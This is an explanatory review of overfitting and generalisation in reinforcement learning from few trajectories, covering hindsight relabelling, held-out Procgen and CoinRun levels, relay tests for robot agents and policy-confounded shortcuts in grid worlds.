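# Overfitting and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning from Few Trajectories

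## Trajectories, goals and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models. What the agent learns can be narrow. Suppose an agent has practised a few routes through a maze, including one from the north gate to the fountain and one from the west gate to the tower. These two routes cross at a junction. The agent now starts at the north gate and is given the tower as its destination. Every step it needs to take lies on a route it has walked many times, and a person who knew both routes would turn at the junction. The agent may instead carry on to the fountain, because every walk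 it has taken from the north gate ended there.

This is an example of overfitting, in which behaviour works on the experience used for training but fails beyond it. Generalisation is success beyond that experience. Both terms come from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and is then tested on examples held back from training. In reinforcement learning, "beyond" can mean several different things, and a method that helps with one may not help with another.

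### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a tutorial introduction to it. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the maze, the state is the agent's cell, an action is a step in some direction, and the reward might be 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. An episode begins in a starting state and ends in a terminal state or when time runs out. Its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. When the agent builds something piece by piece, such as a molecule, the terminal state is the finished object.

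A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy and environment together fix how likely any sequence of states and actions $\tau$ is:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The policy is a factor in the product, so changing the policy changes the data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the distribution of examples in supervised learning is fixed and the loss varies with the predictor, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed and the distribution of episodes varies with the policy. An agent that has settled on a few routes therefore keeps collecting the same few trajectories.

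The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment onward. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value. If the agent has many possible goals, the policy and value function also take the goal $g$ as input, giving a goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a|s,g)$ and a value function $Q(s,a,g)$.

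### Learning from recorded steps

There are two basic ways to estimate Q-values from trajectories, and Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, set them side by side. A Monte Carlo method waits for the episode to end and moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards the return $G_t$ that actually followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves it towards the next reward plus the current estimate for the next step:

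$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and the step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning, a common variant, uses the highest-valued next action instead of the one taken. In the maze, with the tower as the goal, Q-learning first raises the value of the cell next to the tower, then of the cell before that, and so on back to the junction. From there the values can spread up the route to the north gate, which also passes through the junction. In a table of Monte Carlo values, by contrast, the entries for the north gate depend only on how walks from the north gate ended.

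Behaviour cloning treats the recorded actions as correct answers and trains the policy to predict them, without estimating values. This makes it ordinary supervised learning. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal-conditioned form, which draws a trajectory, draws a state and action from it, picks a random later state of the same trajectory as the goal $g$, and raises $\log \pi(a|s,g)$. The procedure is simple and scales well, but it never produces a training example that pairs the north gate with the tower.

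Methods also differ in where their data come from. An on-policy method updates the policy using only trajectories that the current policy has just produced. An off-policy method can also learn from the trajectories of other policies, typically earlier versions of the same agent, which it stores in a replay buffer and samples in small batches. Both are usually online, meaning that the agent keeps gathering experience as it learns. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset and allows no further interaction until training is over. This suits medicine or driving, where experiments are expensive or dangerous, but Levine and colleagues warn that many off-policy methods learn poorly from offline data alone. An offline agent that overestimates the value of an action cannot correct the error by trying the action, as an online agent eventually would.

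### Hindsight relabelling

Rewards that arrive only on success are a practical problem because an untrained agent may never succeed. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, the start and target strings are random, and the reward is −1 at every step until the string matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so in practice the agent will receive only −1.

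Their remedy is to store each episode a second time, relabelled with a goal that the agent did reach. In the simplest version, this goal is the final state. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes a version that samples the new goal from later states in the same episode, recalculates the reward for that goal and adds the altered steps to the replay buffer. A failed attempt at the original goal thus becomes a successful attempt at the new one. On the bit-string task, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push, slide and lift objects from success-or-failure rewards alone.

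Relabelling is valid because the goal affected which actions the agent chose but not how the environment responded to them. It requires an off-policy algorithm, since the agent chose those actions while pursuing a different goal, and a way to compute, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies.

The substitute goal always comes from the trajectory that it relabels. Relabelling the walks in the maze therefore yields examples of going from the north gate to the junction and from the junction to the fountain, but none of going from the north gate to the tower. Andrychowicz and colleagues expected neural networks to generalise to such missing combinations, and wrote that an agent could learn to reach a goal it had never observed in training, but how far networks do this has to be tested by experiment.

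### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The example so far has used one maze, but most tests of generalisation use many variations of a task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes these tests with the contextual Markov decision process, in which each state consists of an underlying state and a context $c$. The environment draws the context from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. In Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines the level. The standard protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range. In Four Rooms, a small grid maze used in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026), the context consists of the starting position, the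 goal position and the doorway positions. A goal can be part or all of a context, so goal-conditioned learning is a special case of this framework.

Write $R(\pi,c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Training on $N$ contexts $c_1,\dots,c_N$ maximises an average over those contexts, whereas the quantity of interest is the expectation over all of them. The generalisation gap is training return minus test return:

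$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi,c_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi,c)\big].$$

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a rich environment, so experimenters estimate it on a large number of held-out contexts.

A policy can have a high average score on its training tasks and a low expected score on new ones. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were hidden from it. The agent solved 85% of these mazes, but on new mazes it did about as well as random movement. The paper's explanation is that such an agent can bump into walls until its movements reveal which of the 128 mazes it is in, then follow the solution for that one.

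The gap can be small for reasons other than good generalisation. A policy that acts at random everywhere has a gap of about zero, and the gap can also be small because the test contexts happen to be easier than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by test return first and using the gap as a supplement.

Wang and colleagues split the gap into intrinsic and external error. Intrinsic error comes from having too few training episodes, even when training and test follow the same distribution. External error comes from a change in the distribution. More data of the same kind reduces intrinsic error but may not reduce external error at all.

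### Four meanings of "unseen"

**States off the usual path.** An agent may fail in its own training environment when something pushes it off its usual route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call success in this situation out-of-trajectory generalisation. They trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a signal at the start shows which end holds the reward, then added a patch of ice that made the agents slip across to the other side. The agents could no longer choose the correct end, even though the ice only forced them onto trajectories that were already possible in the original maze. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, distinguishes this case from tests that change the rewards, the observations or the dynamics. The training environment allows these states, but they fall outside the distribution of states the trained policy visits, and more episodes from the same policy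 would not supply them.

**Start–goal pairs that never occur together.** The agent sent from the north gate to the tower faces such a pair. Bortkiewicz and colleagues isolate this case on a grid divided into quarters. In training, the agent moves boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one; in the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With enough training, the agent sees every starting arrangement and every target arrangement, so each is in distribution on its own, but the pair is out of distribution. Ghugare and colleagues call success on such pairs combinatorial generalisation, and show that even infinite data from the same collecting policies can lack a given pair.

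**New contexts.** A new Procgen level is an in-distribution test, because the same generator produces the training and test levels. The test is difficult because 200 training levels represent that generator poorly. Weltevrede and colleagues call a context reachable if the agent could have arrived at its starting state during training. In Four Rooms, a new starting cell is reachable if the doorways and goal match those of a training maze, and an agent that explored that maze thoroughly needs no generalisation to handle it. A maze whose doorways differ from those of every training maze is unreachable, however much the agent explores.

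New contexts can also be out of distribution. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew training goals from one quadrant of a robot's workspace and test goals from the whole workspace. Both methods it compared did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace, though the one with built-in rotational symmetry held up better. Usage of the term varies. Wang and colleagues class tests on new game levels as mostly external error even when one distribution generates all the levels, which treats the finite training set as its own distribution. Under either usage, training on more levels from the same generator should narrow the gap between training and test performance, but training on more goals from the same quadrant may not.

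When an agent constructs graphs or molecules, generalising can mean handling finished objects it never built in training, because the possible terminal states vastly outnumber those it will ever produce. This question arises most often for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which aim to build each object with probability proportional to its reward. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, studied a space small enough to enumerate, the 72,296 graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours. They picked some graphs of at least six nodes and held them back together with everything that can be built from them. This removes close relatives from training, so the test is harder than holding back graphs at random, which would only test in-distribution generalisation from limited samples. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization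 for Generative Flow Networks*, go further out of distribution by testing on objects that take longer trajectories to build than any in training.

### How much data a trajectory holds

A dataset of ten trajectories with 1,000 steps each contains 10,000 steps, which sounds like a fair amount. But each state follows from the one before, and all the steps of a trajectory share one start, one goal and one context. For this reason Wang and colleagues match the whole episode, and not the single step, with the sample of supervised learning. If returns lie in a range of width $c$ and the policy was fixed beforehand, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average return over $n$ independent episodes differs from its expectation by at most

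$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For ten episodes and 95% confidence, this is 43% of the range. If all 10,000 steps counted as independent samples, it would be 1.4%.

The bound is looser for a learning agent, because the agent chooses its policy by how well that policy did on the same episodes. If it chooses from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ policies, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes $2|\Pi|$. With a million candidates and ten episodes, the bound rises to 94% of the range, which guarantees almost nothing. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so a guarantee needs further assumptions, such as that small changes in state or action have small effects. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error may be far smaller.

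Contexts make the shortage more severe, because an agent can run any number of episodes in the same few contexts. The Procgen protocol allows 25 million steps on 200 levels, an average of 125,000 steps per level, yet $N$ in the generalisation gap is still 200. The extra steps can teach the agent things that hold in every level, such as that walls block movement, but they add little information about how levels differ.

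## How overfitting to few trajectories is measured, and how large it is

In 2018, researchers still commonly tested reinforcement learning agents in the environments they had trained in. A high score in such a test may mean that the agent has learned a skill, or only that it has memorised a few trajectories. Researchers have since developed tests that change the random seed, the reward, the level, the starting state or the task. How much overfitting they find depends heavily on which of these they change.

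### Held-out seeds

Many simulators are deterministic apart from a random seed, which sets details such as the starting state and the goal position. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and used 100 held-out seeds to measure the generalisation gap.

The number of seeds an agent needed depended on the task and on the form of its observations. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents that received four numbers describing the cart and pole did not overfit, but agents that received images of the screen clearly did. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position varies with the seed. Average return on the test seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two and −53 after five, and 100 seeds improved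 it only to −50. In a harder version with five boxes and an input that specifies which one counts, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds. With one training seed, their test return rose slightly and then fell as training continued.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that so few seeds are enough in the simpler tasks because their simulators contain little noise. They also built a task in which the agent uncovers a masked image of a handwritten digit patch by patch and guesses the digit. In that task, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training images.

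New seeds usually draw starting states from the same narrow range as the old ones, so an agent can do well on them and still perform poorly from states outside that range. To widen the range, the same study multiplied the starting state by up to 100. For the Thrower agent trained on 100 seeds, average return fell from −50 to −59. The experiment had no reference agent to show what return was achievable from these starts, so part of the fall may reflect a harder problem rather than a lack of competence.

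### Randomised rewards

In supervised learning, researchers can test for memorisation by giving the training examples random labels. A model that fits such labels must have memorised them, because there is no pattern to learn. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea by randomising rewards. They divided the state space into a few bins, for instance by the angle of the pole in Cartpole, and changed the reward to

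$$\tilde r_i(s,a) = \beta_{i,b(s)}\; r(s,a),$$

where $i$ is the seed and $b(s)$ is the bin containing state $s$. With probability $p$ the multiplier $\beta$ for a bin is a random number between −1 and 1; otherwise it is 1. The multipliers stay fixed for each seed but differ between seeds, so knowing them for one seed is no help with another.

With one training seed, agents in Cartpole and Thrower learned the altered reward. With 100 seeds, they could not memorise all the multipliers and learned the true reward instead. In Cartpole this held until $p$ reached 1, when performance collapsed. In the digit task, a sufficiently large network memorised random labels for 10,000 images, reaching a perfect training score but failing on new images.

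This test measures how much an agent can memorise when memorising is the only way to earn a high reward, not how much it memorises under the ordinary reward, when it could learn a real pattern instead. Cartpole is also poorly suited to the test because its original reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. An agent that pursues any positive altered reward will therefore also keep the pole up and score well on the original task.

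### Held-out levels

Video games with computer-generated levels allow a much larger version of the held-out test. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so the agents differed in the diversity of their experience but not its amount. They repeated the experiment in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the part of the maze around it and needs memory to search efficiently.

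Percentage of levels solved:

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

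When trained on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved nearly all of those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The gap between training and new levels closed at around 16,000 training levels in CoinRun and 128,000 in the mazes. These figures are for a fairly deep network. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels also had a small gap, 1.7 percentage points, but it solved only 87.6% of new levels, compared with 97.8% for the deeper network.

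An in-distribution test like this one can fail to reveal a shortcut. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent that just runs right can score as well as one that looks for the coin. Researchers later altered the levels to distinguish between these two behaviours.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Agents trained for 200 million steps needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The number depends on how much levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, which consists of simple grid worlds, while Procgen needed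 more than 10,000.

In many Procgen games, enlarging the training set beyond a certain size improved performance on the training levels as well as on unseen ones. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the dataset grows, because a larger dataset is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help the agent with others.

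Another of their experiments comes closer to learning from few trajectories. Every episode began on the same first level and followed the same sequence of levels, with the agent advancing when it succeeded and the episode ending when it failed. This resembles training on a classic Atari game. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

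Unsolvable levels explain little of these failures. Procgen does not guarantee that every level can be solved, but its designers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game can be.

### Later results on Procgen

To average over games with different scoring, Procgen studies often use the normalised return

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and $R_{\max}$ approximates the best achievable score. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, raised the mean test score from 0.42 to 0.64 and the median from 0.44 to 0.75 under the standard 200-level protocol. They considered this equal to or better than the best published results at the time. They started from VSOP, an on-policy algorithm designed to explore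 more effectively than PPO, and changed only the network and a few training settings. The network received the last 16 frames instead of one, processed them with filters that span time as well as space, and had twice as many channels per layer. ExpGen, the method of Zisselman and colleagues, instead improves Procgen scores by taking exploratory actions at test time.

Giving PPO a smaller version of the same changes did not help, and in some games it made performance worse. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO gathers new information too slowly and that larger networks more readily memorise repetitive data, but they did not test this explanation directly. On a scale from 0 for a blind agent to 1 for the best achievable play, their mean score was 0.64. Test scores alone do not show how much of the shortfall is overfitting, because some of it may come from levels that the agent could not play well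 even after training on them.

### What a gap leaves out

A generalisation gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well an untrained agent would do. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this by running an agent that acted uniformly at random on the same levels. The clearest example is Heist, a game in which the agent collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem, for a reward of 10 or nothing. PPO agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels averaged 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random play scored 3.15. The agents had learned to solve about 69% of their training levels, but this training brought no measurable benefit on new ones.

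Test scores also depend on whether the agent samples actions from its policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. For the game Miner, Keshari evaluated identical networks both ways after a shorter run of 8 million steps. On new levels, sampling scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 of random play. This is probably because an agent without randomness can repeat the same failing movement until time runs out. In other games, taking the most probable action did better, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found eleven that tested on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions for agents of this type, but nine did so without explicitly specifying it in the evaluation code.

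These results come from agents with modest training budgets, and the 8-million-step agents were weak by Procgen standards. A random agent is also a weak baseline, because in several games an agent could beat it while doing little better than one trained without seeing the screen.

Average scores also combine harmless failures with serious ones. In 2019 OATML, a machine-learning research group at Oxford, counted catastrophes separately from levels solved. In its grid world, an agent could fail by not finding the goal or, catastrophically, by walking into lava. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava in new layouts. The group reduced these catastrophes by averaging the estimates of several networks and by blocking actions that a separate classifier labelled dangerous. In CoinRun, where a jump lasts several steps and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, averaging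 did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

### The relay test

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested whether an agent can cope when it is off its usual path in a familiar environment, which held-out levels do not test. One agent started an episode and another took over partway through.

The experimenters used four simulated robots: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. The algorithms were PPO, TD3, SAC (soft actor-critic) and a version of PPO made robust to small errors in observations. TD3 and SAC are off-policy, and SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Each agent took a turn as the "stranger" that supplied starting states for the others. The experimenters recorded 200 trajectories from the stranger, kept the 100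 with the highest returns and drew five states from each. The agent under test then took control and passed if it continued for 500 steps without falling.

This procedure avoids starting states from which no policy could succeed. Lan and colleagues call a state controllable if a high-return trajectory passes through it with at least the required number of steps remaining. Every starting state came from such a trajectory, so at least one policy could continue from there. They also measured how often the stranger agents themselves failed from these states.

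The table gives the percentage of failures when the stranger and the agent under test used the same algorithm but different random seeds. The strangers' own failure rate is in brackets.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.9) | 60.5 (0.6) | 81.6 (3.9) | 77.0 (0.1) |
| Walker2d | 26.9 (0.8) | 36.9 (0.3) | 70.1 (0.0) | 76.2 (0.6) |
| Hopper | 32.6 (0.4) | 19.8 (0.5) | 56.5 (0.9) | 39.5 (0.0) |
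| Ant | 2.7 (0.6) | 10.0 (1.1) | 3.5 (1.0) | 3.8 (1.3) |

The Humanoid PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time in regular testing but fell in 81.6% of relay starts. The Ant agents did far better because four legs make it hard to fall over. The strangers rarely failed, so the problem was the competence of the agent taking over, not the starting states. Comparisons between algorithms are less certain because the PPO agents trained for one million steps and the SAC and TD3 agents for three million. Results also varied widely between agents, with a standard deviation of 34 points around the 38.0% average for SAC on Humanoid.

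Videos suggest that the Humanoid agents fell after taking over from another agent because they had not practised moving from its posture into their own. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, and agents trained with the same algorithm settled on different postures. Most failures came soon after the takeover. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, 38.0% failed within 500 steps, including 30.7% within the first 100. Training for robustness to small observation errors did not solve the problem, because switching to another agent's posture changes the observations much more than those errors do.

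The measured failure rate depends on which strangers, the agents that supply the starting states, are chosen. When Lan and colleagues used SAC agents trained with randomly chosen settings as strangers, the failure rate of ordinary SAC agents on Humanoid fell from 38.0% to 16.6%, possibly because some of these strangers moved more slowly and were easier to take over from. The test covers only states that the chosen strangers reach, so an agent that passes it may still fail to recover from other controllable states.

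### Resetting to the agent's own past

One remedy is to start some training episodes from states that other agents have visited. Using states from 16 previously trained agents reduced the SAC failure rate on Humanoid from 38.0% to 13.2%. Using states from only one agent raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's trajectories. Training 16 extra agents also takes a lot of computation.

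Lan and colleagues therefore developed self-trajectory augmentation, which starts some episodes from the agent's own earlier states. As the agent improves, its behaviour changes, so its old trajectories contain postures it no longer visits. The method stores a state if the agent collected high rewards over the following 50 steps, which suggests the state was controllable. About 90% of new episodes then begin from a stored state and last at most 100 steps, while the rest begin normally and can last 1,000. For each episode that begins from a stored state, the method draws several candidates and picks the one with the lowest Q-value, because SAC agents assigned lower Q-values to the relay states from which they later fell.

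On Humanoid, the method cut the failure rate with SAC strangers from 38.0% to 5.8%. With strangers trained by robust PPO, the hardest case, the rate fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. Average return from ordinary starts did not fall, and the number of training steps stayed at three million. The choice of states mattered, since picking stored states at random reduced the 38.0% only to 19.7%. Enlarging the replay buffer to keep all past experience reduced it only to 34.1%, so the benefit came mainly from acting again from old states, not from keeping them in the buffer.

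The experiments applied this remedy only to SAC, on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. It also needs rewards frequent enough to identify good states after 50 steps, and a simulator that can return to any stored state, which a physical robot cannot do.

### New tasks for humanoid robots

In *LocoManiLab* (October 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested twelve policies that learn by imitation on a simulated humanoid robot. The testbed has 234 tasks in household and office scenes, such as opening a fridge or taking an object from a drawer. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their developers had already trained these models on other data. The researchers then trained each policy on 100 tasks, with about 51 human demonstrations per task, and made separate versions for single-step tasks and for tasks that combine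 several steps.

XR-1, the policy that did best on unseen tasks, succeeded in 80.2% of trials on its training tasks, 25.2% on new tasks in familiar scenes, and 8.2% on new tasks in new scenes. The runner-up on unseen tasks, DM0.5, succeeded in 77.9%, 16.6%, and 15.5% respectively. On single-step tasks alone, XR-1 still fell from 85.2% to 23.7%, so the larger share of multi-step tasks among the new tasks does not explain the decline.

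The new tasks were possible, since people had demonstrated each one and the testbed based its time limit on the length of those demonstrations. They may still have been harder on average than the training tasks, and no policy was trained on them to check this. The new-scene results are less precise because they cover only 11 tasks with ten trials each, and those tests change both the task and the scene. Each policy was trained only once, so the study does not measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

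A separate experiment varied the number of demonstrations on ten bathroom tasks. One policy, GR00T N1.7, improved its success rate on single-step tasks from 33.0% with 10 demonstrations per task to 69.8% with 50, averaged over five motion controllers. Its success rate on multi-step tasks levelled off between 30 and 50 demonstrations. Increasing the number to 100, which was tested with only one of the controllers, improved just one of the four combinations of policy and task type. Training updates increased in proportion to demonstrations, so these gains combine the effects of more data and more computation. All the tests used the training tasks, so they did not measure whether more demonstrations per task help a robot with tasks it has never seen.

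## Shortcuts and wrong goals learned from narrow experience

Each humanoid agent in the relay test had learned to balance in one posture, because its own trajectories included no other. Suau and colleagues explain failures like this as policy confounding, in which a policy that always behaves the same way creates correlations in its own training data and the network learns to rely on them.

### How a policy creates a shortcut

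Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, the T-shaped maze with the patch of ice. The signal at the start is green or purple, and the correct exit has the same colour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct exit, -1 for the wrong exit and -0.1 for every step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so the network also receives a record of recent observations.

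Early in training, the agent wanders and can arrive at a given cell after either signal, so it needs to remember the signal to pick an exit. With practice it finds short routes, and it may settle on the top row after a green signal and the bottom row after a purple one. If the two routes do not overlap, each cell on them is now visited after only one of the signals. Location alone is then enough to predict the reward, and a network that stops using the signal performs just as well in training.

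The ice breaks this link between location and signal. After seeing green, an agent slides from the top row to the bottom row. All its recent experience in the bottom row led to the purple exit, so it takes that exit.

Suau and colleagues define a state representation as a selection of the observed variables. A representation is Markov if the selected variables are enough to predict the reward and the next representation from every state. A Markov representation is minimal if removing any variable would make some of those predictions fail. In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the current location. A weaker condition, π-Markov, requires correct predictions only in the states that the policy π visits. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, location alone meets this weaker condition everywhere after the starting cell.

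The difference between the two conditions is the difference between observing a location and setting it. Write $L$ for the agent's location at the end of the episode:

$$R^{\pi}(L=\text{green exit}) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(L=\text{green exit})) = \pm 1.$$

On the left, someone watches the trained agent arrive at the green exit. The agent goes there only after a green signal, so the reward must be 1. On the right, the "do" operator from causal inference means that someone places the agent at the green exit. Its location now gives no information about the signal, so the reward could be 1 or −1. A policy confounds a representation when observing the representation's value and setting it lead to different predictions of the reward or the next state.

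They prove that a policy confounds a representation if the representation omits a variable that the minimal representation needs but still predicts correctly in every state the policy visits. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the predictions would also hold in the states the policy never visits. The representation would then be Markov with fewer variables than the minimal one, which is impossible.

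A shortcut can also rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. An agent that always starts in the same cell and takes the same steps can choose its actions based on elapsed time rather than its location. Suau and colleagues interpret several earlier findings this way, including agents that used a game's timer or background clouds as cues and agents that memorised action sequences in deterministic Atari games. A world model can similarly learn to ignore its action input if the recorded policy always took the same action in each state.

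The risk is highest late in training, when the agent repeats a few trajectories and these make up most of its training data. The network may then lose distinctions it learned earlier. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would not lose them, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

### Tests in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues tested this account in the Frozen T-Maze and two other small grid worlds, averaging results over 10 random seeds. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It cannot see whether it has the key, so it must remember where it has been. Training episodes start at the key's end of the corridor, so a trained agent near the door always has the key. Test episodes start near the door, without the key.

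Diversion shows that the problem can arise even when no information is hidden. The agent sees its row and column in a two-row grid and learns a route that stays in the top row. Once it had learned this route, the row indicator stopped varying during training, so the network could ignore it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three worlds, PPO agents' return in the altered test world rose at first, then fell as they committed to one way of solving the training task. DQN (deep Q-network) agents still performed optimally in both the training and test worlds long after their policy had converged. PPO is on-policy, whereas DQN is off-policy and its replay buffer contained trajectories from many earlier policies.

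Buffer size affected the results in all three worlds. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN did well with a buffer of 100,000 steps, but with one of 10,000 steps its test performance declined because recent, nearly identical trajectories had replaced the varied early ones.

More random behaviour helped in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion but was not enough in Key2Door. DQN normally reduced its share of random actions to zero over the first 20,000 steps. When the share stayed at 10%, DQN could generalise in the Frozen T-Maze even with the small buffer. PPO's test performance no longer declined when the experimenters replaced 20% of its actions with random ones.

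Figures in *Breaking Habits*, Suau's follow-up paper, suggest why. In its version of Key2Door, an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the last location in the corridor. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has it on 99.9%. There are only two actions, so replacing 20% of a perfect agent's actions with random ones still leaves it taking the best action 90% of the time. Such an agent would almost never be at the door without the key, so the correlation would remain despite the noise.

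To check that the PPO network had stopped using the signal in the Frozen T-Maze, Suau and colleagues switched the signal in its recorded observations from green to purple and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect near the exit, where the signal matters. By 100,000 steps, it affected only the first move. The network had learned to use the signal near the exit and then lost this ability as its routes became fixed.

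### The size of each update

The contrast between PPO and DQN might suggest that learning from the current policy's data is enough to cause the problem. *Breaking Habits* complicates this. Many algorithms of PPO's kind update the policy using the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average value of the state. The paper proves that if the network uses a representation $\Phi$ that lumps some states together, the advantage equals

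$$A(s,a) = \big(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\,|\,\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P^{\pi}(s,a|\Phi(s))$ is the share of this state and action among all the cases that the network represents the same way, and $\tilde Q$ is the average Q-value of the other cases. Common cases therefore have smaller advantages than rare ones.

In Key2Door, suppose the network uses only the agent's location and the agent takes the best action 90% of the time. At the last location, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and the corresponding advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. If the update uses advantages, a single routine success changes the policy very little, while a single failure changes it a lot. If the update uses Q-values instead, each routine success has a large effect and the failure has none.

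PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the training and test versions of all three worlds, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. Standard PPO uses advantages too, but most implementations first rescale them within each batch to a fixed spread, which makes the small advantages of common cases large again. In Key2Door, this rescaling alone brought the failure back. PPO's earlier failures may therefore have come from this implementation detail as well as from its narrow data.

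Training on advantages may also help indirectly. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using several equally short routes, so their training data stayed more varied. The experiments do not separate the effect of this variety from the direct effect of larger updates for rare cases.

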